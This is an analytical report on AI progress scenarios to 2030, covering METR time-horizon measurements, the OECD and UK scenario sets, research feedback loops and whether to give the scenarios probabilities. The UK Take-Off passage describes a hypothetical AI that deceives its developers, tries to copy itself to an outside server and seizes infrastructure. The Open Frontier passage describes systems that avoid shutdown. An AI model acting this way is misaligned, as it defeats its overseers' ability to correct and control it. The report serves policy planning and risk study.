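In METR (2026), one of the original METR paper's main authors wrote that many people "overstate the precision of our time horizon measurements". For example, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* used a larger set of 228 tasks in January 2026 and raised GPT-5's estimate from 138 minutes to 214, with a confidence interval from 117 to 480. The new estimate is close to the OECD's mistaken 217 only by coincidence.

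Errors in the human task times add more uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data to allow for these errors. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

An error in the starting point affects some scenarios more than others. If GPT-5's true horizon was 2.3 times the estimate, the horizon would reach a calendar month about eight months earlier in Progress Continues and four months earlier in Progress Accelerates, where it would still become infinite on the same date. In Progress Slows, it would reach a calendar month almost five years earlier, because the later doublings take so long.

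The growth rate matters more. METR's larger task set gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, compared with about seven months for the whole period since 2019. Both are reasonable readings of "current rates". Over 58 months, the faster rate would give a horizon of about three years, instead of the 30 days in Progress Continues. Kwa and colleagues had already suggested that the trend might have sped up since 2024, so the OECD's choice of the long-run average was cautious.

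Past data may not even settle the shape of the curve. METR found that an exponential fitted its data on models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which, like the curve in Progress Accelerates, becomes infinite at a fixed date. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) used a different statistical model and found that four shapes, including one that levels off, fitted the data equally well but gave different forecasts. The 95% interval for when the horizon reaches 125 years was June 2031 to October 2033 under steady exponential growth, and July 2028 to March 2032 under a quadratic trend. If Moss is right, planners cannot tell which scenario the world is in by fitting curves to these data.

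### Whether equal multiples are equal gains

All four growth rules count doublings, which assumes that a doubling means much the same wherever it occurs. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises by the same amount each time the time humans need for it doubles. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated each task's difficulty from how the AI systems performed on it, and used a flexible curve to relate that difficulty to human time.

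The curve was close to METR's straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks of those lengths were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On all 12 of their measures, Nguyen and Fithian's models also predicted results on tasks not used to fit them better than the baseline, a variant of METR's model, did.

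They do not dispute the exponential growth in measured horizons. When they rescaled estimated ability and plotted it directly, the result almost matched METR's chart. The chart may therefore track rising capability well even where its values in minutes are misleading.

GPT-5's 137-minute horizon is well beyond the flat stretch, so this criticism does not much weaken the OECD's starting point, but it weakens the projections more. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why time and difficulty should have the same relationship for tasks longer than those tested. If difficulty flattened again for tasks between a week and a month long, the horizon could rise sharply with little real improvement in AI. If difficulty rose more steeply, AI could keep improving while the horizon barely moved, and planners watching only that number might think they were in the plateau case.

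METR has little evidence about long tasks to settle this. It had human timings for only five of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and it says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The Progress Continues scenario passes 16 hours in April 2027, with five and a half of its eight doublings still to come. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

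### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes during the task. They found that AI did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This supports applying the doubling time, but not the horizon itself, to work outside the test.

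Reliability is another problem, because few employers would accept work that fails half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter than at 50%. Moss argues that even METR's 80% figures are about ten times too high, because they describe a task of typical difficulty and don't account for how widely difficulty varies among tasks of the same length.

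*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from another index of AI capability were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 35 months at the OECD's rate. If that gap stayed constant, an organisation could keep the curve for Progress Continues and make its dates three years later. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would mean that time horizons for real work also double more slowly and need a separate curve.

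## What would bring each case about

A growth rule sets the pace of a scenario, but planners also need a reason for that pace, because the reason affects what else happens. AI progress might slow because a war cuts off the supply of chips, which would make them scarce and expensive. It might also slow because investors lose interest, in which case chips would be plentiful and cheap.

All four cases depend on the same few inputs. Developers train a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned. This takes computing power, or compute. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the compute used to train frontier models has more than quadrupled every year since 2010. Algorithms have also improved, and the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

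Effective compute combines growth in compute with improvements in algorithms. Compute quadruples each year, which is two doublings, and better algorithms add another one and a half, for a total of about three and a half doublings a year. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, growth in effective compute would fall by more than half but would not stop. It might fall further, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. A shortage of chips alone is therefore more likely to slow AI than to halt it.

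### The plateau case

Progress would stop only if the methods that drive it stopped producing gains. In the OECD's Progress Stalls scenario, making models larger no longer makes them much better, and nobody invents anything as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Since 2024, developers have also relied on reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for reasoning that reaches a correct answer. This works best in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. If the resulting skills do not carry over to other work, these gains could run out as well.

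Progress might stall for lack of money before researchers run out of ideas. Each generation of OpenAI's main models has used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before. After a disappointing generation, investors might refuse to pay for the next, leaving researchers with less compute for the experiments that could restore progress. Hobbs and colleagues add that regulation or public opposition could stop development.

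They compare this case to passenger aircraft, which became much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, which made flying faster impractical for ordinary travel. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but few people could afford a ticket. AI could plateau in the same way if better systems remained possible but cost more than customers would pay.

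The use of AI could spread even during a plateau, because it depends on prices, software, staff training and the law, all of which can change while the models stay the same. Similarly, far more people fly today than in 1960, although aircraft are no faster, because airlines cut fares, opened routes and made flying safer. Some firms may find a plateau helpful, since they could redesign their work around a model without expecting a better one to replace it within months.

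In Progress Stalls, people in 2030 still give AI detailed instructions, supply the background it needs and check its answers. AI quickly does clearly defined tasks that would take a person hours, but it loses track of what it is doing on longer ones. It remembers only by keeping notes, and it cannot join a group conversation smoothly. Robots manage only simple tasks in controlled settings. This description fits the systems of 2025, but those of late 2026 are much stronger.

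Most of the evidence for a plateau dates from before 2026. Hobbs and colleagues cite signs that scale alone was bringing smaller gains than developers had expected. But in November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR found no shortage of compute or data holding the company back (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

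An investment collapse is harder to rule out. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In 2026 it has been growing at an annual rate of eightfold, so a lack of customers is unlikely to cause a collapse for now. But companies build data centres for the demand they expect, and Hobbs and colleagues cite a projection that the five biggest-spending US companies would invest $736 billion in 2025 and 2026. If revenue grew much more slowly than planned, those companies could have trouble paying for the capacity even while their sales were rising.

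Governments could also impose a halt. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, but his appeal was not binding, and METR found faster progress at Anthropic over the same period. A government-imposed plateau would be less stable than a technical one, because developers could resume work as soon as the rules changed.

### The slow case

In the slow case, each further improvement takes more resources than the last. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to the discovery of antibiotics. Scientists discovered many between the 1940s and the 1960s, but discoveries slowed once existing methods had produced the easy finds. AI researchers may likewise have tried the most accessible ideas first.

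Costs could have the same effect. The cost of compute for training a frontier model rose by a factor of 2.8 a year from 2015 to 2024. At that rate, it would multiply by about 170 in five years. The power needed has grown by a factor of 2.3 a year. Data is another constraint. AI-generated text is filling the web and could make it worse training material, although models can also generate practice problems and check their own solutions.

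The estimates that Hobbs and colleagues use imply that developers could train a model with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030, and that power would start to limit growth around then. METR also found no bottleneck at Anthropic, which is further evidence against a slowdown in the near future. The slow case remains plausible for 2030 if, for example, chips run short or investment falls before then.

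In the Government Office for Science's two slow scenarios, rapid progress continues until 2028. By 2030, AI writes nearly all code, beats experts in fields where a computer can check the results, and performs like a competent assistant on clearly defined tasks. It still needs people to step in occasionally, and it is weak at original ideas, open-ended work and keeping skills it learned after release. Because this is well beyond what today's systems can do, a team that wants a true plateau has to write its own scenario.

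The two slow scenarios have different causes. In Slow Burn, limits on compute, the design of current models and a shortage of good data for specialised work slow progress. A market correction in 2028 reduces lending and business investment and closes many start-ups, but does not cause a recession. Developers then compete on price and turn existing models into better products, which suits China's strengths in energy and manufacturing.

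Daily life in Slow Burn changes less than many people expected. Legal liability, unreliable systems and public opposition keep organisations from giving AI much freedom. Job losses fall mainly on junior staff and people who do routine tasks. Many office workers manage several AI agents and spend more time framing problems and checking results. Computer security mostly keeps up with attackers, but hostile states use persuasive agents to influence voters, and many young people depend on AI companions for friendship or therapy.

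In Open Frontier, geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Firms turn to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. These almost catch up with the best closed systems, and Chinese models become the standard choice outside the United States and Europe. Small businesses can adapt AI cheaply, so productivity rises considerably. But technology, finance and professional services firms lay off many junior staff and some middle managers.

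The same openness makes AI harder to control. Criminals can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, and AI can run hacking campaigns lasting weeks. Operators occasionally lose control of systems, which then gather resources and avoid being shut down.

A slowdown may also end suddenly. If the design of current models is the obstacle, as in Slow Burn, a new design could restart rapid progress in the 2030s. The office suggests that organisations might use the extra time to prepare, or get used to slow progress and be caught off guard.

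### The exponential case

Research problems get harder as people solve the easy ones, so exponential progress continues at a steady rate only if money, compute and talent grow just fast enough to compensate. Hobbs and colleagues compare this case to Moore's law. The computing power of chips doubled about every two years for five decades, and chipmakers kept up that pace by spending more and more on research.

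In the OECD's Progress Continues scenario, compute and data keep growing at about their recent rates until 2030, and either reasoning training or new algorithms continue to improve AI. In the Government Office for Science's two middle scenarios, AI automates a large share of AI research, but limits on compute and high-quality data diminish the returns and prevent runaway progress.

In this scenario, by 2030 people give AI general directions and it completes digital projects that would take a professional a month or more. Its main weakness is continual learning, the ability to learn lasting skills on the job. Developers partly make up for this with databases of notes, frequent retraining and very large context windows (the amount of material a model can consider at once). A new human accountant learns within a few weeks how a particular client keeps records, while an AI accountant might work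 from good notes about the client but adapt poorly when something happens that the notes do not cover.

Open-ended judgement may be another lasting weakness. METR found in April 2026 that AI agents could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks, but their judgement has lagged behind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, which were easier to check.

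The best current evidence for the exponential case is that the same generation of systems can complete long tasks but has weak judgement. That gap may not last, because METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. If judgement keeps improving at that rate, AI could leave the exponential case and reach AGI before 2030. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so planners may not get a clear answer soon.

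The UK scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy describe almost identical AI capabilities but opposite effects on jobs, partly because the cost of running AI differs. In Augmented Growth, demand for AI exceeds what the electricity grid and data centres can supply. Organisations have to choose where to use their limited compute, which helps keep people in most jobs and gives the labour market time to adapt. In Transformation Economy, better algorithms and a larger supply of energy and compute make an AI worker much cheaper than a human one. The change is also abrupt, with firms automating many roles at about the same time from 2029.

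In Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents lead allied countries to agree on safety standards, but they cannot confirm that everyone complies. Many workers lose skills they no longer practise and struggle when the AI fails. Public services still improve, and the economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s.

Transformation Economy also brings better healthcare and cheap expert advice, but most of the benefits go to asset owners and a minority of highly skilled workers. Many sectors hire far fewer beginners, so there are fewer people to replace experienced staff who leave. Software firms and brokers lose their business to AI agents that can do the same work. The government collects less income tax while paying more in benefits, and AI becomes the decisive political issue.

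### The explosion case

The explosion case usually depends on AI doing AI research, but Hobbs and colleagues also allow for ordinary causes of acceleration, such as more investment and new breakthroughs. They compare this to DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 as new methods replaced old ones. Sequencing machines did not design their successors, so the example shows that a technology can speed up for a while but not that a feedback loop would work.

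The loop speeds up if researchers improve faster than the problems they work on get harder. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and his colleagues measure this with the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work a fixed set of computers can do. If r is greater than 1, doubling the research more than doubles the efficiency, and progress accelerates.

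To see why, suppose that AI does all the research and that the number of chips is fixed. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. The next doubling, however, requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one did. The time it takes, as a multiple of the time the last one took, is therefore:

q = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

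This multiplier applies to software efficiency, whereas the OECD applies a similar one to time horizons. The table shows how different values of r lead to different cases.

| Returns to research (r) | q | Time for each doubling | Resulting case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | Nearly three times as long as the last | Slow |
| 0.73 | 1.3 | 30% longer than the last | Slow, at the OECD's rate |
| 1 | 1 | The same as the last | Exponential |
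| 1.18 | 0.9 | 10% shorter than the last | Explosion, at the OECD's rate |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 39% shorter than the last | Explosion |

*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a midpoint of 1.2. The midpoint gives a slightly faster acceleration than the OECD's, but the range includes values below 1, at which fully automated research keeps slowing down. Automating the research therefore does not guarantee an explosion. Even if r were above 1, it could not stay there forever, because software efficiency must have some limit.

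### The compute bottleneck

The calculation above assumes that more AI researchers produce proportionally more research. Critics object that researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so if compute stayed fixed, a thousand times as many researchers would not make discoveries a thousand times faster.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and compute for experiments matter equally:

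research = √(labour × compute)

If compute is fixed, doubling the labour increases research by a factor of only √2, or about 41%. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if r is greater than 2. With r at 1.5, each doubling would take 21% less time than the last if compute did not matter. In this model, it would take 12% longer, so a plausible-looking explosion would become the slow case.

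The bottleneck could be even tighter if every experiment needed a fixed amount of compute, because extra researchers would add nothing once the chips were fully in use. It would be looser if better researchers chose better experiments or learned more from small ones. Some estimates of r already allow for limited compute, and applying the higher threshold to these would count the bottleneck twice.

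### AI's share of AI research in 2026

*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, September 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise.

According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then graded the findings on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous.

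Claude models made these judgements about Claude's own role. Claude's share of the work also does not directly measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude took over 26% of researchers' work and the rest took as long as before, they would get about 1.35 times as much done (1/0.74). A larger gain would have to come mostly from tasks that people and AI do together.

Other measures vary widely. Engineers at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a METR survey, 349 technical workers typically thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, though METR gave reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Among earlier trials that Hobbs and colleagues reviewed, one found that developers completed tasks 26%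 faster with AI, while another found that AI slowed experienced developers by about 20%.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment that does not rely on people's own estimates. Researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment shows how much one newer model can add on a single well-defined task, but it does not measure the benefit of AI over no AI.

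### METR's findings at Anthropic

METR also examined whether such gains were speeding up Anthropic's progress as a whole. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

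Estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders can therefore check the benchmark argument but not the stronger case METR says it saw.

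Data on unreleased models makes it much harder to argue that there was a single jump with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at public models could conclude this. The result also surprised people who follow the subject closely, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

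Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that AI must be speeding up the researchers much more than twofold. If software and training compute used to contribute equally to progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. In her model with equal roles for labour and compute, tripling the rate of research takes nine times as much labour. Her full range is four to nine times.

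Cotra then raises her estimate to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar gain, about 12, but both numbers are much less certain than the estimate they are based on. If the true acceleration were 1.4, the same method would give a far smaller gain in labour.

If AI's help doubled the rate of progress and then raised it no further, the result would be exponential progress with a shorter doubling time, not an intelligence explosion. Cotra thinks the new rate is unlikely to hold steady by itself. The human workforce is growing no faster than before while ideas are getting harder to find, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. If it rises faster than that, the acceleration compounds, and she calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

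The extrapolation assumes that AI will take over the parts of research that it still does badly. METR's assessors wrote that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that this might come soon. The weak results on designing evaluations suggest the same limitation, since deciding what is worth testing is part of research. But METR found nothing that would clearly stop further acceleration over the next year. There is now direct evidence for the early stage of an intelligence explosion, and the main uncertainty is whether the feedback will keep growing.

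### The UK's Take-Off

In the Government Office for Science's Take-Off scenario, automated research sets off rapid self-improvement, and the feedback keeps growing. From 2029, the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They learn continuously, pursue goals over any length of time and coordinate faster than people can follow. Science makes decades of progress in a few years, although clinical trials and other physical steps still take time.

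The leading American companies have merged into a partnership with the US government, which keeps the best systems to itself. Close allies get limited access several months later, and the public uses systems about six months behind the frontier. China has nationalised its AI industry and is catching up. Each side fears that falling even slightly behind would leave it defenceless against cyberattacks, so both neglect safety. Britain has little influence over either.

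The leading system acquires a goal of resisting human control during training, and its developers don't notice. It deceives them well enough that each incident looks isolated and each repair seems to work. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server. Officials dismiss the concerns because of the race with China, and the system gains control of critical infrastructure. People still formally approve major decisions, but they can no longer understand most of the recommendations they sign.

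Economic growth returns to post-war boom levels while unemployment rises above recession levels. As in Transformation Economy, only half the people who lose their jobs find new ones, and a growing share of national income goes to people who own assets. Heavy investment and spending on luxury goods keep the economy growing even as millions of people have less to spend.

Some of these consequences follow from the speed of progress, but the hidden goals come from the scenario's security score. The office gave the scenario the lowest possible score for security, and chose it separately from the top score for capability. The British set has no scenario in which an intelligence explosion happens and developers keep control of their systems. Such an explosion would still bring mass unemployment and a struggle over who owned the technology.

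## Whether to give the cases probabilities

Planners have to decide how seriously to take each case. The OECD and the British government publish their scenarios without probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts from experts and the public, asks people to assign a probability to each scenario.

### Reasons for leaving probabilities out

Hobbs and colleagues give the practical reason that too much about AI progress is uncertain for anyone to assign accurate likelihoods. They interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The AI performance the specialists expected in 2030 matched the Progress Slows and Progress Continues scenarios, but all of them considered a wide range of scenarios plausible, and they had little confidence in their own dates.

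The Government Office for Science gives a reason of principle against assigning probabilities. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, in which people do not know the outcomes or even the range of possibilities. A car insurer faces risk. It cannot tell which drivers will crash this year, but it has records of many similar drivers. Nobody has records of past intelligence explosions, and the office argues that collecting more data or calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty.

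Giving the cases probabilities is also technically difficult, because probabilities must add up to 100% across outcomes that exclude each other and cover every possibility. The future could combine elements of several British scenarios or move from one to another. The OECD's four scenarios do not cover every possibility, since AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then stop.

Some planners project less far ahead instead of assigning probabilities. The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* gives three projections without probabilities. They end after 36 months because the institute thinks projections beyond that point stop being useful for decisions.

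The line between risk and deep uncertainty is less sharp than the British office suggests. People can hold a degree of belief about an event that will happen only once, and can revise that belief when they get new evidence. The office itself rewrote its 2023 scenarios because so much had changed. Although it declines to rank the scenarios it kept, it judges likelihood when it discards other combinations as implausible and when it writes that AI systems will "likely" work more autonomously by 2030.

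### What the expert panel answered

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which surveys computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry every month for three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) published its first results in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. One question asked how likely slow, moderate and rapid progress were by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cancer cures by itself. In the slow one, it is a useful assistant but does not transform society. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

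These figures were not quite probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) points out that the question asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. Someone certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" answers 23%, and so does someone who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it. The first may think it almost impossible that "rapid" will be the most popular answer. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a corrected version that describes the 23% as a share of panellists.

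### Probabilities and growth forecasts

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report a second survey, in which they asked for the probability of each scenario. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the 4,866 experts invited completed it.

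The scenarios described what AI could do by 2030, whether or not people had adopted it. An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | AI does years of research in months or days |
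| Freelance software | AI handles half the jobs that take an experienced person a day | AI handles almost all the jobs that take five days | AI surpasses all freelance engineers |
| Robots | Robots unload dishwashers in some homes | Robots wash dishes as fast as people | Robots can help in any home or factory |

Respondents judged which of the three scenarios would best match the future overall, so every possible future fell under one of them. This leaves no gaps, but it groups a plateau with slow progress, and an intelligence explosion with less dramatic kinds of rapid progress.

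Every group in the survey thought the rapid scenario was the least likely. On average, economists gave the slow scenario 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave 45.0% to slow and 12.6% to rapid, and the public gave them 40.8% and 18.1%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that AI experts were close to the economists, with 62% for moderate and rapid together.

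Respondents also forecast American economic growth, first overall and then on the assumption that each scenario came true. The table gives the median forecasts of annual growth:

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
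| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

By the institute's calculation, an extra percentage point of growth would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050. Economists also expected rapid progress to reduce the share of adults working or looking for work from about 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing roughly half the fall. They were very unsure about their forecasts. Their typical 80% range for annual growth in 2045–49 in the rapid scenario was 1% to 7%.

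Karger and colleagues asked for conditional forecasts, which allowed them to separate two kinds of disagreement. Experts who disagree about the economy in 2050 might expect different AI systems, or expect the same systems to have different effects. Most of the disagreement was of the second kind. Even if a finance ministry had exact probabilities for the speed of AI progress, the larger uncertainty, about AI's effects, would remain. The British scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy address that uncertainty directly, since AI is equally capable in both but has opposite effects on jobs.

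AI may also have reached the software part of the slow scenario within months of the survey's end. The best systems had a 50% time horizon of 17 hours in April 2026, so they should have been able to complete more than half of METR's eight-hour tasks, although real freelance jobs are messier than those tasks.

### Weights that nobody writes down

An organisation that declines to assign probabilities still has to divide its time and money among the scenarios. If it gives each one equal weight, the weights depend on how someone drew up the list, not on a defensible judgement about AI. An intelligence explosion would get 25% in the OECD's set, 20% in the British set and nothing in the World Economic Forum's.

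Users also weight scenarios by leaving some out. When the UK's health department dropped the two slow British scenarios, it in effect gave them a weight of zero. It may have thought them unlikely, or too easy to be a useful test. A written probability estimate would have shown which reason applied and let colleagues challenge it.

Probabilities also help planners compare an unlikely disaster with a likely inconvenience. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance by 2030 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, if progress is slow. If progress is rapid, the figure is 1%. Multiplying these by the economists' probabilities for the two scenarios gives:

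- **Slow:** 0.386 × 0.08% = 0.03%
- **Rapid:** 0.14 × 1% = 0.14%

The rapid scenario is much less likely than the slow one but contributes more than four times as much risk. The totals are rough because the calculation combines answers from two surveys. Still, a planner who dropped the rapid scenario as improbable would ignore most of the combined risk from the two scenarios.

People drop cases with low probabilities, which is one of the main arguments against publishing probabilities. A 14% chance is only slightly lower than the chance of rolling a six on a die, but once a report calls it "unlikely", busy managers may stop preparing for it. Without a number, they have less excuse to skip the scenario.

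Critics also object to false precision. An average of 14.0% summarises widely differing guesses but looks like a measurement. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates for the slow scenario ranged from 16.5% to 60%. The estimates also depend on whom researchers ask and how, as the gap between LEAP's 23% and the economists' 14% suggests.

Ranges solve part of this problem. A planner could give the explosion case a probability of "5 to 30%" and check whether the plan would change within that range, since the exact probability matters only if it would change the decision. Planners need a separate rule to avoid neglecting unlikely scenarios, such as testing every plan against every scenario regardless of its probability.

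### Why detailed stories seem likelier

Scenarios need detail to be useful for testing plans, but detail distorts people's judgement of how likely they are. Suppose a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten such steps, it is about 11%. Each new step can only lower the probability or leave it unchanged, yet the longer story may feel more believable because it explains how one event leads to the next.

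The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this with professional forecasters in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave higher estimates, although any year with both events is also a year with the suspension. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

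The British Take-Off scenario adds many such details to automated AI research, including the merger of American developers. An intelligence explosion does not require these details, but they can affect how likely readers think it is. One reader may think it more likely because the account is so complete, while another may dismiss it because the merger seems far-fetched.

Considering several scenarios can also make people's probabilities inconsistent. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, reports experiments in which participants estimated the chances of different futures for Canada, including the secession of Quebec, and for Japan. They then broke these futures into more specific scenarios and judged how likely each one was. Their probabilities now added up to more than one, which cannot be correct for futures that exclude each other.

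When people think about one scenario, they find reasons why it might happen and raise their estimate of its probability, without lowering their estimates for the others by the same amount. Tetlock found the effect stronger among "foxes", his name for experts who draw on many ideas, than among "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea. Foxes were better forecasters overall, but their openness to different possibilities led them to give too much probability to too many scenarios.

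If a team's estimates for the four AI cases are 30, 40, 50 and 30%, they total 150%. Dividing each by 1.5 gives 20, 27, 33 and 20%, which fixes the total but doesn't correct for a vivid story making its case seem more likely. A team can reduce that distortion by estimating each probability from the case's short definition, before anyone writes the narrative.

Tetlock's results are sometimes a reason to distrust scenarios, but they also favour writing probabilities down. A team that keeps its judgements private can make the same error of giving scenarios probabilities that don't add up to one, and not notice because nobody can check the total. Tetlock co-wrote the Karger survey, in which the researchers checked that each person's scenario probabilities added up to one and invited people to revise answers that didn't.

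### AI 2027 and its most likely year

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) aimed to predict what would happen, unlike the OECD and British teams. They wrote one very detailed scenario, largely month by month, in which AI automates AI research and leads to superintelligence by the end of 2027. The scenario has two endings, a race and a slowdown, which begin from roughly the same premises. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

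The title caused a misunderstanding. When they published the scenario in April 2025, 2027 was the authors' most likely single year for AGI, known in statistics as the mode. Many readers took it for the median, the date by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. A simple example shows how far apart these can be:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
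|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 5% | 50% |

In this invented forecast, the most likely year for AGI is 2027, but the median is the end of 2030. The two differ because AGI could arrive many years after 2027 but only a little before it.

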